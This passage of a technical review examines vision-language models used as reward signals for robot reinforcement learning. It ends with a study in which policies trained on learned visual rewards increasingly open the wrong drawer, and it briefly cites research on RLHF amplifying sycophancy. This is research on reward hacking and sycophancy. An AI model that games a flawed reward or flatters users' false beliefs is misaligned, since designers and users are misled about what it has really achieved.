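Errors in the labels can then slow learning down, but they can't make a wrong behaviour optimal. In one test, a program that gave the wrong label every time replaced the VLM. Over 20 runs, the agents still learned to open a door.

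With this method, agents learned to press the button faster than agents trained on the hand-written dense reward. Müller and Kudenko point out that the dense reward isn't potential-based, so it can lead to suboptimal policies. Here again, a method that uses a VLM did better than a hand-written dense reward, but the VLM's labels were only 59 percent accurate. The VLM just helped the agent find the goal, which a hand-written success signal defined.

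### Tasks that one image can't describe

RL-VLM-F depends on a single image showing how well the task is going. Chen and colleagues show the limits of this with RingWorld, where the agent has to move clockwise around a loop. Clockwise and anticlockwise laps pass through the same states, so a reward that depends only on the current state gives both the same total. Agents trained with such a reward failed. Chen and colleagues also found that the learned reward for the same demonstration changed considerably between two points in training.

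The paper's method, VLM-AR3L, uses the VLM's labels to train a second network that compares the current image with one from 16 steps earlier. This network outputs +1 for clear progress, −1 for clear regress and 0 otherwise. The agent receives an equal mix of this reward and an RL-VLM-F reward. The table gives success rates in percent on the four Minecraft tasks.

| Task | Hand-written dense reward | Success signal only | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L |
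|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat Spider | 99 | 84 | 53 | 85 |
| Milk Cow | 38 | 37 | 50 | 95 |
| Shear Sheep | 67 | 47 | 47 | 70 |
| Hunt Cow | 58 | 15 | 29 | 52 |

The dense reward beats RL-VLM-F on three of the four tasks. VLM-AR3L comes much closer to the dense reward overall and clearly beats it on Milk Cow. But the baseline on that task is weak, because Fan and colleagues' dense reward reached 63 percent there when the agent also practised its own best episodes. As with RoboCLIP's kitchen tasks, the result shows only that VLM-AR3L's reward was easier to learn from.

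### ERL-VLM: ratings instead of comparisons

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, have the VLM rate one image or short sequence at a time, typically as bad, average or good. Each query needs fewer images, and the software doesn't have to discard pairs that look equally good. Their method, ERL-VLM, scales the predicted return R to lie between 0 and 1 and places boundaries b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on between the ratings. The probability of rating i is proportional to

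exp(−(R − b_i)(R − b_{i+1}))

The exponent is positive only when R lies between a rating's two boundaries. For example, if the boundaries are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and the return R is 0.6, the exponents for bad, average and good are −0.06, 0.02 and −0.08, so "average" is the most likely rating.

Ratings have the same problem that made raw scores fail on the drawer task. Early in training, nearly all ratings are "bad", so a reward model can fit the data by predicting "bad" every time. Luu and colleagues therefore include examples of every rating level in each training batch, give rare ratings more weight, and use a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

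The number of rating levels also needs tuning. Two worked best for Sweep Into, where the cube is either in the hole or not, and three worked best for the drawer task. With only two, the VLM sometimes rated a fully open drawer as bad. Along expert demonstrations, the ratings matched actual success or failure 90 percent of the time for Sweep Into, 65 percent for the drawer and 67 percent for soccer.

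Luu and colleagues include the environment's own reward as a baseline, which is a dense reward in Meta-World and a success signal in ALFRED, a simulated household where they used 20 kitchen tasks. They plot learning curves for the simulations from three runs per method. In the text, they report that ERL-VLM beat the environment's reward on two of ALFRED's four task types, picking up objects and putting them somewhere. The success signal already marks exactly when these tasks are done, so ERL-VLM's advantage must come from guidance along the way. They make no similar claim about the dense rewards in Meta-World.

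They also tested ERL-VLM on three tasks with a real robot arm, using 50 human-controlled demonstrations of each. For opening a drawer, ERL-VLM succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for a reward of 1 at the end of each demonstration and 23 percent for plain imitation. The goal given to the VLM was to open the drawer until a green line was fully visible, which defined "open" by something a camera could check, much as a distance threshold defines it in code.

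When Luu and colleagues reran RL-VLM-F with a newer Gemini model, it matched its original results on Sweep Into and the drawer task but did worse on soccer. CLIP and RoboCLIP did better than first reported. RL-VLM-F also nearly failed in ALFRED, where it had only 75 comparisons per task. Its original lead over the other methods may depend on the set-up and on having thousands of labels.

### PrefVLM: adding human labels

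*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) reintroduces human feedback. Its method, PrefVLM, scores every image in two 50-step segments of behaviour with LIV, a contrastive model related to CLIP, and labels the segment with the higher total as preferred. It then measures how improbable each label is under the current reward model, using −ln P, the same quantity as the Bradley-Terry loss.

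PrefVLM keeps labels with low surprise, such as 0.11 for a label to which the reward model gives a probability of 0.9. It treats labels with very high surprise as wrong and reverses them; a probability of 0.05, for example, gives a surprise of 3.0. It sends some of the uncertain cases in between to a person, whose answers are used to train the reward model and adapt LIV to the task.

On five Meta-World tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels performed as well as PEBBLE, a standard method for learning from human preferences, did with 2,000. After adapting LIV on one task, such as closing a window, PrefVLM needed only 500 labels for a related task, such as opening one. Agents trained on LIV's preferences alone had no meaningful success on any of the five tasks. LIV is a weaker model than the generative VLMs in RL-VLM-F, so this failure doesn't show that those models also need human help.

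Filtering the labels without human input didn't solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues explain that when the reward model is trained on noisy labels, the filter amplifies the errors. If the reward model has already learned a mistake, labels with the same mistake match its predictions, so the filter keeps them and may reverse the correct ones. Human labels interrupt this cycle because they don't depend on the reward model.

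### Offline training and a real dressing task

Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024) apply RL-VLM-F to recorded data in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*. The VLM compares images from the recordings, a reward model trained on those comparisons scores every recorded step, and an algorithm learns a policy from the scored recordings without collecting new data. They compare this with the same algorithm using the benchmark's own reward and using a constant reward. The table shows the success rates for opening a drawer, averaged over three seeds.

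| Source of the recordings | Benchmark's reward | VLM preferences | Same reward for every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 99% | 91% | 19% |
| Partly trained policy | 95% | 85% | 84% |
| Expert policy | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With expert recordings, the reward hardly matters because the agent can succeed by copying what it sees. Random recordings are a better test of the reward, and there the VLM's preferences were nearly as good as the benchmark's reward. The benchmark's reward also did better on random recordings of the other three tasks: soccer (30 to 23 percent), CartPole and rope straightening. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) reports better offline results when the policy learns directly from the VLM's preferences, and suggests that RL-VLM-F's reward model needs extra tuning for recorded data.

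Venkataraman and colleagues tested how label errors affect learning by reversing some of the labels taken from the benchmark's reward. On the random drawer recordings, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time with a quarter of the labels reversed, but never with three quarters reversed. Success also fell to zero when the errors were concentrated on pairs of similar states. This matters because VLMs make most of their mistakes on similar images, and an agent has to learn from small steps.

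The real-world task was to pull one sleeve of a garment up to a person's shoulder. The recordings came from an earlier study with human participants and included failed attempts. GPT-4o compared 4,000 pairs of images. The test used two substitutes for a human arm, with three garments and five attempts per garment on each. On a manikin, the policy and an imitation method each covered about 90 percent of the arm. On a robot arm with a very different shape, held away from the body, the policy covered 83 percent and the imitation method 32 percent.

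The imitation method kept moving forward instead of following the forearm, so the garment often got stuck. The policy trained on the VLM's preferences worked much better on an arm unlike any in its data, which is encouraging for the off-distribution test. But the two methods also used different learning algorithms, and neither was compared with a hand-written reward, so the VLM's contribution isn't clear.

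The VLM made some serious mistakes on this task. From certain camera angles, it missed that the robot was still holding the garment and treated the person as already dressed. It also reported a hanger that wasn't there. An image also can't show how hard the sleeve is pulling on an arm, which matters to the person being dressed. The tests limited that force with a force sensor and a hand-written limit of 7 newtons.

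## RoboReward and Robometer: reward models trained on robot data

Mistakes like GPT-4o's imaginary hanger make it risky to use a general-purpose VLM as a reward without further training. In 2026 two groups tried to reduce such mistakes by training VLMs on large collections of robot videos. RoboReward scores a finished attempt from 1 to 5, while Robometer estimates progress after every frame and can compare two attempts. Both are meant to work on many robots and tasks without further training, unlike RL-VLM-F, which trains a new reward model for every task.

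### Where general-purpose models go wrong

Lee and colleagues examined Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialized for reasoning about robots. In one video, a robot reaches for a drawer handle, fails to grasp it and slumps to one side. The model gave this attempt 5 out of 5 for "pull the drawer out", but gave a 2 to an attempt in which the drawer opened. It also gave a 5 to a robot that had been told to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

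Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe the videos. It named the objects correctly, including the label on a can of green beans. But its description of the first video included a secure grasp and a successful pull, neither of which the video clearly shows. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model infers a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. If so, it will be least reliable on near misses, which are common once a robot has partly learned a task.

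### Turning successes into failures

Most robot videos show successes, because people record them to teach robots by imitation, but a reward model also needs examples that deserve low scores. Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 episodes from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million real-robot demonstrations, and gave each episode a score of 5. They added RoboArena, in which people run robot policies on tasks they choose themselves and score the results.

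Lee and colleagues created more examples of failure in two ways. The first pairs an existing video with a new instruction. A video of a robot placing a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, describes the video and plans the new instructions, a small Qwen model writes them, and GPT-5 mini checks the result. The second method cuts the video short but keeps the original instruction. They fine-tuned two open Qwen3-VL models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B), on 45,072 examples.

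Without the artificial failures, the 4B model's mean error on Lee and colleagues' benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. With the changed instructions but no shortened videos, the error was 1.08. The error on RoboArena hardly changed, probably because RoboArena already supplied real failures from the same robot platform.

Lee and colleagues chose progress scores after fine-tuning pretrained policies with different learned rewards on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while those trained on a learned yes-or-no judgement did much worse. The simulator supplied the labels for all the reward models.

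### RoboRewardBench

To compare reward models, Lee and colleagues built RoboRewardBench, a set of 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, with task descriptions that don't appear in RoboReward's training data. A person checked every label against the video, and the team discarded those it didn't justify. Many of the earlier experiments lacked a fixed-behaviour test like this, with people as the final judges.

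The table gives the mean absolute error for seven of the 22 models. The overall error is an average across the datasets, and the last three columns show errors on individual datasets. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

| Model | Overall | RoboArena | Picking and placing (UCSD) | Two-armed towel handling (Tokyo) | Table setting and coffee (Austin) |
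|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 1.59 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 1.37 | 0.28 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 1.28 | 1.93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 | 0.37 | 1.79 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 2.07 | 0.30 |

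RoboReward 8B has the lowest overall error by a small margin, but its accuracy depends heavily on the robot and scene. It is almost perfect on one dataset and less accurate on another than always guessing 3 would be. Fine-tuning made the 8B Qwen model less accurate on the towel and table-setting tasks. A designer with a new robot therefore can't rely on the average error to predict how accurate the model will be on that robot. The general-purpose models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

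The labels may favour GPT-5 mini, which beats the larger GPT-5, and RoboReward, which was trained on labels made in the same way. GPT-5 mini had already rejected examples whose labels it judged wrong, and only one person checked each remaining example, with GPT-5 mini's written reasons shown next to the proposed score. RoboArena is a better test because its scores originally came from people evaluating the robots. Fine-tuning reduced the 8B model's error from 0.89 to 0.66 on the Open X-Embodiment datasets, but only from 0.85 to 0.77 on RoboArena. RoboReward still came first there, while GPT-5 mini did worse than the Qwen model without robot training.

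### RoboReward against a human judge

Lee and colleagues also used RoboReward 8B to train a real robot arm on two tasks that neither the policy nor the reward model had seen. They started from a policy that had learned by imitation and trained it further with one of three rewards, given at the end of each attempt. For the human reward, a person judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

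| Reward | Moving the toy monkey to the towel | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward was clearly useful, but the human reward did better on both tasks, by five trials on one and two on the other. Those gaps are small enough to be chance. The comparison did not include a hand-written dense reward, which on a real robot would require some way to measure the positions of the monkey and the drawer.

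### Robometer: learning from comparisons

RoboReward needs a score for every training video. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, wanted to use failed attempts that nobody had scored. For a successful demonstration, they label progress by elapsed time:

progress at frame t = t / T

where T is the number of frames, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. This makes no sense for a robot that carries a marker most of the way to a cup and drops it. But it is still easy to say that a successful attempt was better, and Robometer learns from comparisons like this.

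Robometer is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model with three added outputs: progress at each frame, whether the task is complete at that frame, and which of two videos better follows the instruction. Training minimizes the sum of the errors on all three. Some comparisons pair a success with a failure at the same task. Others pair videos of different tasks and use the instruction for one of them; the mismatched video is labeled as the worse of the two, and its progress label is 0 throughout. Liang and colleagues also rewind part of a successful video, so that the robot appears to undo its work, and lower the progress labels to match.

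Robometer's dataset has just over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. It includes RoboReward's training set and several collections of failed attempts.

The comparisons improved something that progress labels barely taught. Liang and colleagues measured two abilities on videos from new set-ups at three institutions. The first is value-order correlation, which measures how steadily the reward rises with time during a successful attempt. The second is Kendall's τ, which measures how well the final rewards rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task:

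τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

One attempt of each of the three kinds gives three pairs to compare. If the model orders two pairs correctly and reverses the third, τ is 0.33. If it instead gives both attempts in the third pair the same score, τ is 0.67.

With progress and success labels alone, the value-order correlation was 0.93, but τ was only 0.31. Adding comparisons raised τ to 0.54, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64, while the correlation stayed about the same. A reward model can track progress in successful attempts almost perfectly and still be poor at recognizing failure, so a test that uses only successful demonstrations can be misleading.

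### How much better is Robometer?

| Model | Correlation with time, familiar datasets | Correlation with time, new set-ups | Kendall's τ, new set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer, RoboReward's data only | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer, all data | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Liang and colleagues report that Robometer has 14 percent better rank correlation than "state-of-the-art baselines" and a 32 percent relative gain in telling successful from suboptimal attempts. Their summary doesn't name the baselines, but both figures are consistent with a comparison to RoboReward 4B. Robometer's correlation is 20 percent higher on familiar datasets and 7.5 percent higher on new set-ups, which averages to about 14 percent. The 32 percent gain matches the τ of 0.66 given in their text, but their table lists 0.64, which would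 make the gain 28 percent. RoboReward's five-point scale may also put it at a disadvantage because it produces more ties.

On RoboRewardBench, a version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data had an error of 0.75, which is better than RoboReward's 4B model but worse than its 8B model.

Liang and colleagues also report that robots trained with Robometer had 2.4 to 4.5 times the success rate of the best baseline across three different uses.

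Robometer was compared with RoboReward 4B in online training, where a robot arm learned from its own attempts. Training with either reward model started from π₀, a pretrained policy that succeeded 20 percent of the time. The success rate for moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table reached 85 percent with Robometer and 55 percent with RoboReward. For putting corn in a pot and then putting on the lid, it reached 70 percent with Robometer and stayed at 20 percent with RoboReward. The reported 2.5-fold advantage for Robometer is the average of the two tasks' ratios. Averaging the success rates first gives 77.5 percent against 37.5 percent, a factor of about two.

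The factor of 2.4 comes from offline training on a mixture of good and failed recordings of tasks such as putting bread in an oven. For each task, Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the better of two baselines, RoboReward 4B and a success signal given at the end of a recording. This is the closest the study comes to a real-robot comparison with a conventional reward, and Robometer did better. As with ERL-VLM in the simulated household, the advantage came from guidance during the task.

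The factor of 4.5 comes from imitation learning, not reinforcement learning. Robometer picked useful clips from unlabelled recordings, and a policy learned by imitating them. The baselines used clips picked by RoboReward, SigLIP (a contrastive model like CLIP) and STRAP (a method designed for retrieving robot recordings).

Robometer's online reward also had a hand-written part. For the bowl task, the reward at each step before success was

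r = predicted progress − 1

A robot that stays at 90 percent progress loses 0.1 per step until it finishes or runs out of time. If the predicted progress were the whole reward, the robot would gain 0.9 per step by staying there, much as the Minecraft agents could collect reward by staring at a portal. Robometer's designers still had to turn its progress estimate into a reward that favoured finishing.

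### Rewards for the wrong object

RoboReward also made a serious error in the bowl experiment. In the cluttered scene, it often gave a score of 5 when the robot handled the wrong object. During training, it reported success correctly 6 times and incorrectly 45 times, whereas all 18 of Robometer's reports of success were correct. In the two-stage task, RoboReward often gave a 5 when the corn had landed near the pot, and the policy trained with it tended to drop the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

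RoboReward's training data included videos, scored 1, in which the robot handles the wrong object for the instruction, but those examples evidently weren't enough for this scene. Errors also had more chances to matter because Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to score finished attempts, while here it scored attempts in progress and a score of 5 ended them. If a model checks each attempt 30 times and wrongly reports success in 2 percent of checks, with independent errors, it will count about 45 percent of failed attempts as successes.

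Each model's counts come from its own training run, so the two models didn't judge the same videos. In a separate test on fixed pairs of videos, Robometer picked the video that matched the instruction 97.6 percent of the time. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out the wrong-object failures that *CriticHack* reports in policies trained against learned rewards.

### Is the training objective responsible?

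Robometer differs from RoboReward in its data, its outputs and its training objective, so it is hard to tell which change helped. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the training objective in contrastive models. They trained the same SigLIP2 model on the same 132 Meta-World demonstrations with six objectives, then tested each version on three tasks left out of training.

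The simplest objective was a triplet loss, which compares an earlier and a later frame of a demonstration:

loss = max(0, S_early − S_late + α)

S is a frame's similarity to the instruction, and α is the margin by which the later frame's similarity should exceed the earlier frame's. With a margin of 0.2, similarities of 0.5 for the earlier frame and 0.6 for the later one give a loss of 0.1, while 0.5 and 0.8 give a loss of zero.

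The triplet loss picked the frame with the higher hand-written reward 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 66.4 percent for the objective from R3M and 52.1 percent for the one from LIV, both earlier methods. The triplet loss had the best average value-order correlation, at 62.6 percent to R3M's 61.4 percent, but that difference is well within the variation between demonstrations. No objective worked well for opening a door. LIV's training was unstable and needed a different learning rate, so it may have scored lower partly because of its settings.

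Roy and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent progress from more elaborate objectives may come from data and architecture instead. They didn't train any policies or test generative models like Robometer, but their warning applies to it. Robometer's method raised τ from 0.50 to 0.55 with RoboReward's data and the same 4-billion-parameter base model. The larger dataset raised τ by another 0.09, so the method seems to help, but the data contributed more.

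### Training from scratch

Most of the robots in these experiments had some skill before reinforcement learning began. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, argue that dense learned rewards are much less useful to an agent that starts with none. They think VLMs are better at determining whether a task is done than at scoring progress precisely, so their method, VLMeg, uses GPT-5.5 as a success detector without further training.

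For each task, VLMeg uses three to five expert videos to adapt a video generator. At the start of an episode, the generator produces a video of the task being completed from the current starting position. If the agent never comes close to the final part of that video, VLMeg gives no success reward and skips the query. Otherwise it sends GPT-5.5 the starting image, the last generated frame and the agent's most similar frame, and asks whether the task is complete. The reward at each step is

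r = exploration bonus + 10 × success

where success is 1 or 0 for the whole episode. The exploration bonus rewards the agent for following the generated video.

VLMeg outperformed RoboReward, Robometer and three other reward models on all 12 Meta-World tasks that Liu and colleagues tested. This is good evidence that the existing reward models perform poorly when an agent starts from scratch in an unfamiliar simulator. It is weaker evidence that success detection works better than dense rewards, because VLMeg also uses an exploration bonus, which is itself a dense reward learned from expert videos. Without that bonus, the agent had too little guidance to learn efficiently. RoboReward had no such bonus, and its single score applied to every step of the episode. A fairer test would replace GPT-5.5 with RoboReward in VLMeg and keep everything else the same.

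Other results also count against a general rule. Liang and colleagues trained a version of Robometer on tasks from one simulator, then used it to train agents from scratch on two other tasks in that simulator, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Those agents learned two to four times as efficiently as agents given only the success signal. Lee and colleagues found learned progress scores more useful than learned success judgements, although their success detector was a small fine-tuned model that had no picture of the finished task. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, adding reference images raised the VLM's accuracy from 42 to 100 percent.

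VLMeg's detector also depends on the agent finishing in roughly the expert's pose. When the arm's position differed from the expert's, the VLM recognized success in only 20 percent of images of a closed tap. An agent that found another way to close the tap might therefore get no success reward, the same problem RoboCLIP had with its single demonstration.

### Intent as progress towards an instruction

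In this line of work, "intent" has come to mean progress towards an instruction, as labelled from demonstrations. RoboReward's rubric considers only the final state, so a robot that swings dangerously close to someone's face can still score 5 for putting a cup on a shelf. The instructions for GPT-5 mini also treat some requirements as minor, such as letting go of the object at the end. A robot that never releases the cup could therefore score 4, even if the designer needs the cup released before the next job.

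Robometer's labels measure progress by the time elapsed in a demonstration, so a pause counts as progress. Operators often kept recording after a demonstration was finished, so Liang and colleagues watched ten videos from each source and chose one cutoff for the whole source. They acknowledge that Robometer can't directly sense contact forces and isn't trained to predict safety-critical states.

The designer's wording still matters too. When Liang and colleagues gave Robometer a brief instruction and a video of a robot making coffee, its progress estimate stalled or sometimes fell. With a more detailed instruction, the estimate rose steadily. VLMeg's prompts go further. The one for pressing a button is a success check hand-written in English for a VLM to apply. It warns that the post under the button may get shorter before the button is fully down, and that this doesn't count as success.

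These labels reflect what demonstrators did and what annotators thought an instruction required. For opening a drawer, that is probably close to what most designers want. In these training experiments, the rewards that a person gave Lee and colleagues' robot come closest to a designer's own judgement, and they produced the highest success rate on both tasks.

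## CriticHack: what policies learn when trained against visual rewards

In the bowl experiment by Liang and colleagues, RoboReward often rewarded the robot for handling the wrong object, yet the policy trained on it still improved. Success rates can therefore rise even when the reward favours the wrong behaviour. In *CriticHack*, published in October 2026, Luo and colleagues measured what policies learn in that situation by training the same policies on learned and hand-written rewards and recording which object the robot acted on.

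### The drawer experiment

In the main task, a simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The drawer above it starts partly open. An episode is a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. If the task fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further, the episode is a wrong-object failure. Any other failed episode is an "other failure". These labels come from the simulator's record of the drawers, while the reward models receive only camera images and the instruction.

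The starting policy is a diffusion policy, which produces short sequences of actions by refining random noise in steps. It learned from demonstrations and had no contact with learned rewards. Each training run then used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 5,040 episodes, with one reward at the end of each. In the Robometer runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the task was complete at the last of eight video frames. The hand-written alternative was

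completion = min(opening of the middle drawer / 54 mm, 1)

This is a success signal with partial credit, so a drawer pulled out 27 mm earns 0.5. The position of the upper drawer does not affect the signal.

The table shows the results on 512 test episodes per policy, with changes in percentage points from the starting policy.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
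| None (starting policy) | – | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Completion reward | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

After training on Robometer, the robot opened the right drawer in about 27 percent of episodes and failed by opening the wrong one in 25 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the designer considers opening the wrong drawer. If one such failure cancels out one success, training on Robometer did slightly more harm than good. Training on the completion reward would still be worthwhile if each such failure cancelled out eight successes.

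The effect is unlikely to be chance. Every Robometer run added at least 9.2 points of wrong-object failures, and no completion run added more than 4.1. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more runs per reward, and the two groups still didn't overlap. There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 runs into two groups of eight, and only two separate the runs without overlap.

The comparison of success rates favours the completion reward, because that reward and the success test use the same 54 mm threshold. The comparison of wrong-object failures is fairer, since neither reward contains a term for the upper drawer. The hand-written reward came closer to the designer's intent on those failures simply because opening the upper drawer earned nothing.

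The hand-written success check is also flawed, because it counts an episode as a success even if the robot pulls out the upper drawer too. Such episodes made up about half of the 10-point gain in success over all eight Robometer runs, and about a quarter of the 14.5-point gain under the completion reward. A designer who wanted the other drawers left alone would need to add that condition to the code.

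The recipe in the table comes from the bowl experiment. It penalizes each step before success and ends the episode when Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. On stored drawer episodes, this success test fired on 89 percent of wrong-object failures and only 73 percent of successes. It also fired earlier for the wrong drawer, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the right one. Opening the wrong drawer therefore stopped the per-step penalty sooner, although the penalty was meant to encourage the robot to finish the task.

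Luo and colleagues then ran the simulator-trained policies on a real robot arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, 40 for each of the three policies trained on that reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

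The Robometer policies failed by opening the wrong drawer in 29 trials and succeeded in 21. The two rewards' wrong-object rates differ by 14.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain but its size is not.

### Why accuracy checks missed the problem

Before training on a reward model, a designer would normally check that it can separate successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer had a good overall AUROC of 0.85, but it dropped to 0.54, barely better than guessing, when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

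The overall figure is a weighted average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of failure. The starting policy failed 424 times, and 72 of those were wrong-object failures, or 17 percent. The AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, so

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

In most failed episodes, the robot achieves very little, and Robometer detects these failures easily. They account for most of the overall AUROC, so it would stay above 0.75 even if Robometer ranked every wrong-object failure above every success.

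To test what Robometer's score depends on, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos under different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", videos in which the robot opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those in which it opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer evidently distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another. RoboReward 8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin, with 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top drawer on its five-point scale.

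This seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that Robometer picked the video matching an instruction 97.6 percent of the time. But the mismatched videos in that test came from other tasks, which may differ from the instructed one in the action, the objects or both. Robometer was trained on the same kind of mismatch, and removing those examples lowered Kendall's τ, which measures how well it ranks attempts, from 0.64 to 0.56. Learning to tell two drawers apart probably takes harder examples, and Luo and colleagues recommend training on videos in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

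The gap between average accuracy and trained behaviour also has a theoretical basis. Fluri and colleagues proved that a low average error does not guarantee low regret. Suppose a model is exact except that it scores wrong-object failures as full successes. If these failures make up 1 percent of the test data, its average error is 0.01, but a policy that always opens the wrong drawer gets the highest possible predicted reward and achieves nothing. If the failures are rarer in the data, the average error falls, but the policy is just as bad.

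Their guarantee of low regret when the error is low enough still holds, because how low the error must be depends on the data. If every kind of behaviour makes up at least 5 percent of the data, an overall average error of 0.001 means an average error of at most 0.02 on any one kind. Robot policies can produce so many kinds of behaviour that no realistic test set will cover them this evenly.

Accuracy can be a poor guide for another reason. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves, for language models, that training is slow when the reward varies little across the starting policy's outputs. A reward model that ranks everything correctly but gives nearly identical scores can therefore be less useful than a less accurate one whose scores vary more. In the drawer task, Robometer's scores varied a lot, but some of that variation favoured the wrong drawer.

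### The growth rule

Luo and colleagues explain which outcomes grow by using a known result about a common training objective. The objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

E[r] − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

KL divergence measures how much the new policy's mix of behaviour differs from the starting policy's, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy's probability of each output is the starting policy's probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

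Write k for 1/β, the strength of optimization. Adding up the episodes that end in a given outcome gives

new share = old share × (average of exp(k·r) for that outcome) / (average of exp(k·r) for all episodes)

When k is small, exp(k·r) is close to 1 + k·r, so the ratio is approximately

1 + k × (mean reward for the outcome − mean reward for all episodes)

Under weak optimization, an outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the average. Wrong-object failures can become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they outscore the average episode. This is easy when most episodes are failures in which little happens.

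The drawer task shows how this works. Robometer's mean scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and about 0.18 for other failures, and the average over all episodes was 0.32. With k = 2, each episode's weight is exp(2 × score):

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean score | Weight | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
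| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

The products add up to 2.08, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow, while the share of other failures shrinks. If Robometer had scored wrong-object failures at 0.18 as well, success would have risen to 34 percent and wrong-object failures would have fallen to 11 percent.

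This example gives every episode the mean score for its outcome and uses an illustrative value of k. Luo and colleagues did the calculation with the actual scores of 512 starting episodes, choosing k to match the rise in reward during training. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2.

The formula predicts the direction of a change in success more reliably than its size. For one other reward, it predicted a gain of 33 points when the real gain was 16. Reweighting can only make existing behaviour more or less common, while training a whole network also creates new behaviour.

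Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had already derived the same condition for language models that learn from human preferences. Under weak optimization, a model becomes more likely to endorse a user's false belief if the reward model gives agreement a higher average score than correction. For any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, they prove that

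change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / m

where p is the starting share and m₁, m₀ and m are the averages of exp(k·r) for answers with the behaviour, answers without it, and all answers. With the drawer figures, p is 0.141, m₁ is 3.39, m₀ is 1.87 and m is 2.08, which gives the same rise of about 9 points as the table. The factor p(1 − p) means that a behaviour the starting policy never shows can't grow in this way, however highly the reward model would score it.

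Under strong optimization, the highest individual scores matter more than the averages. Luo and colleagues studied a second starting policy whose earlier training had included both RoboReward and Robometer. Of the 16 episodes that Robometer scored highest in that study, 13 were wrong-object failures. In a simpler experiment, they kept the network fixed and used training only to choose among 24 preset noise sequences. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

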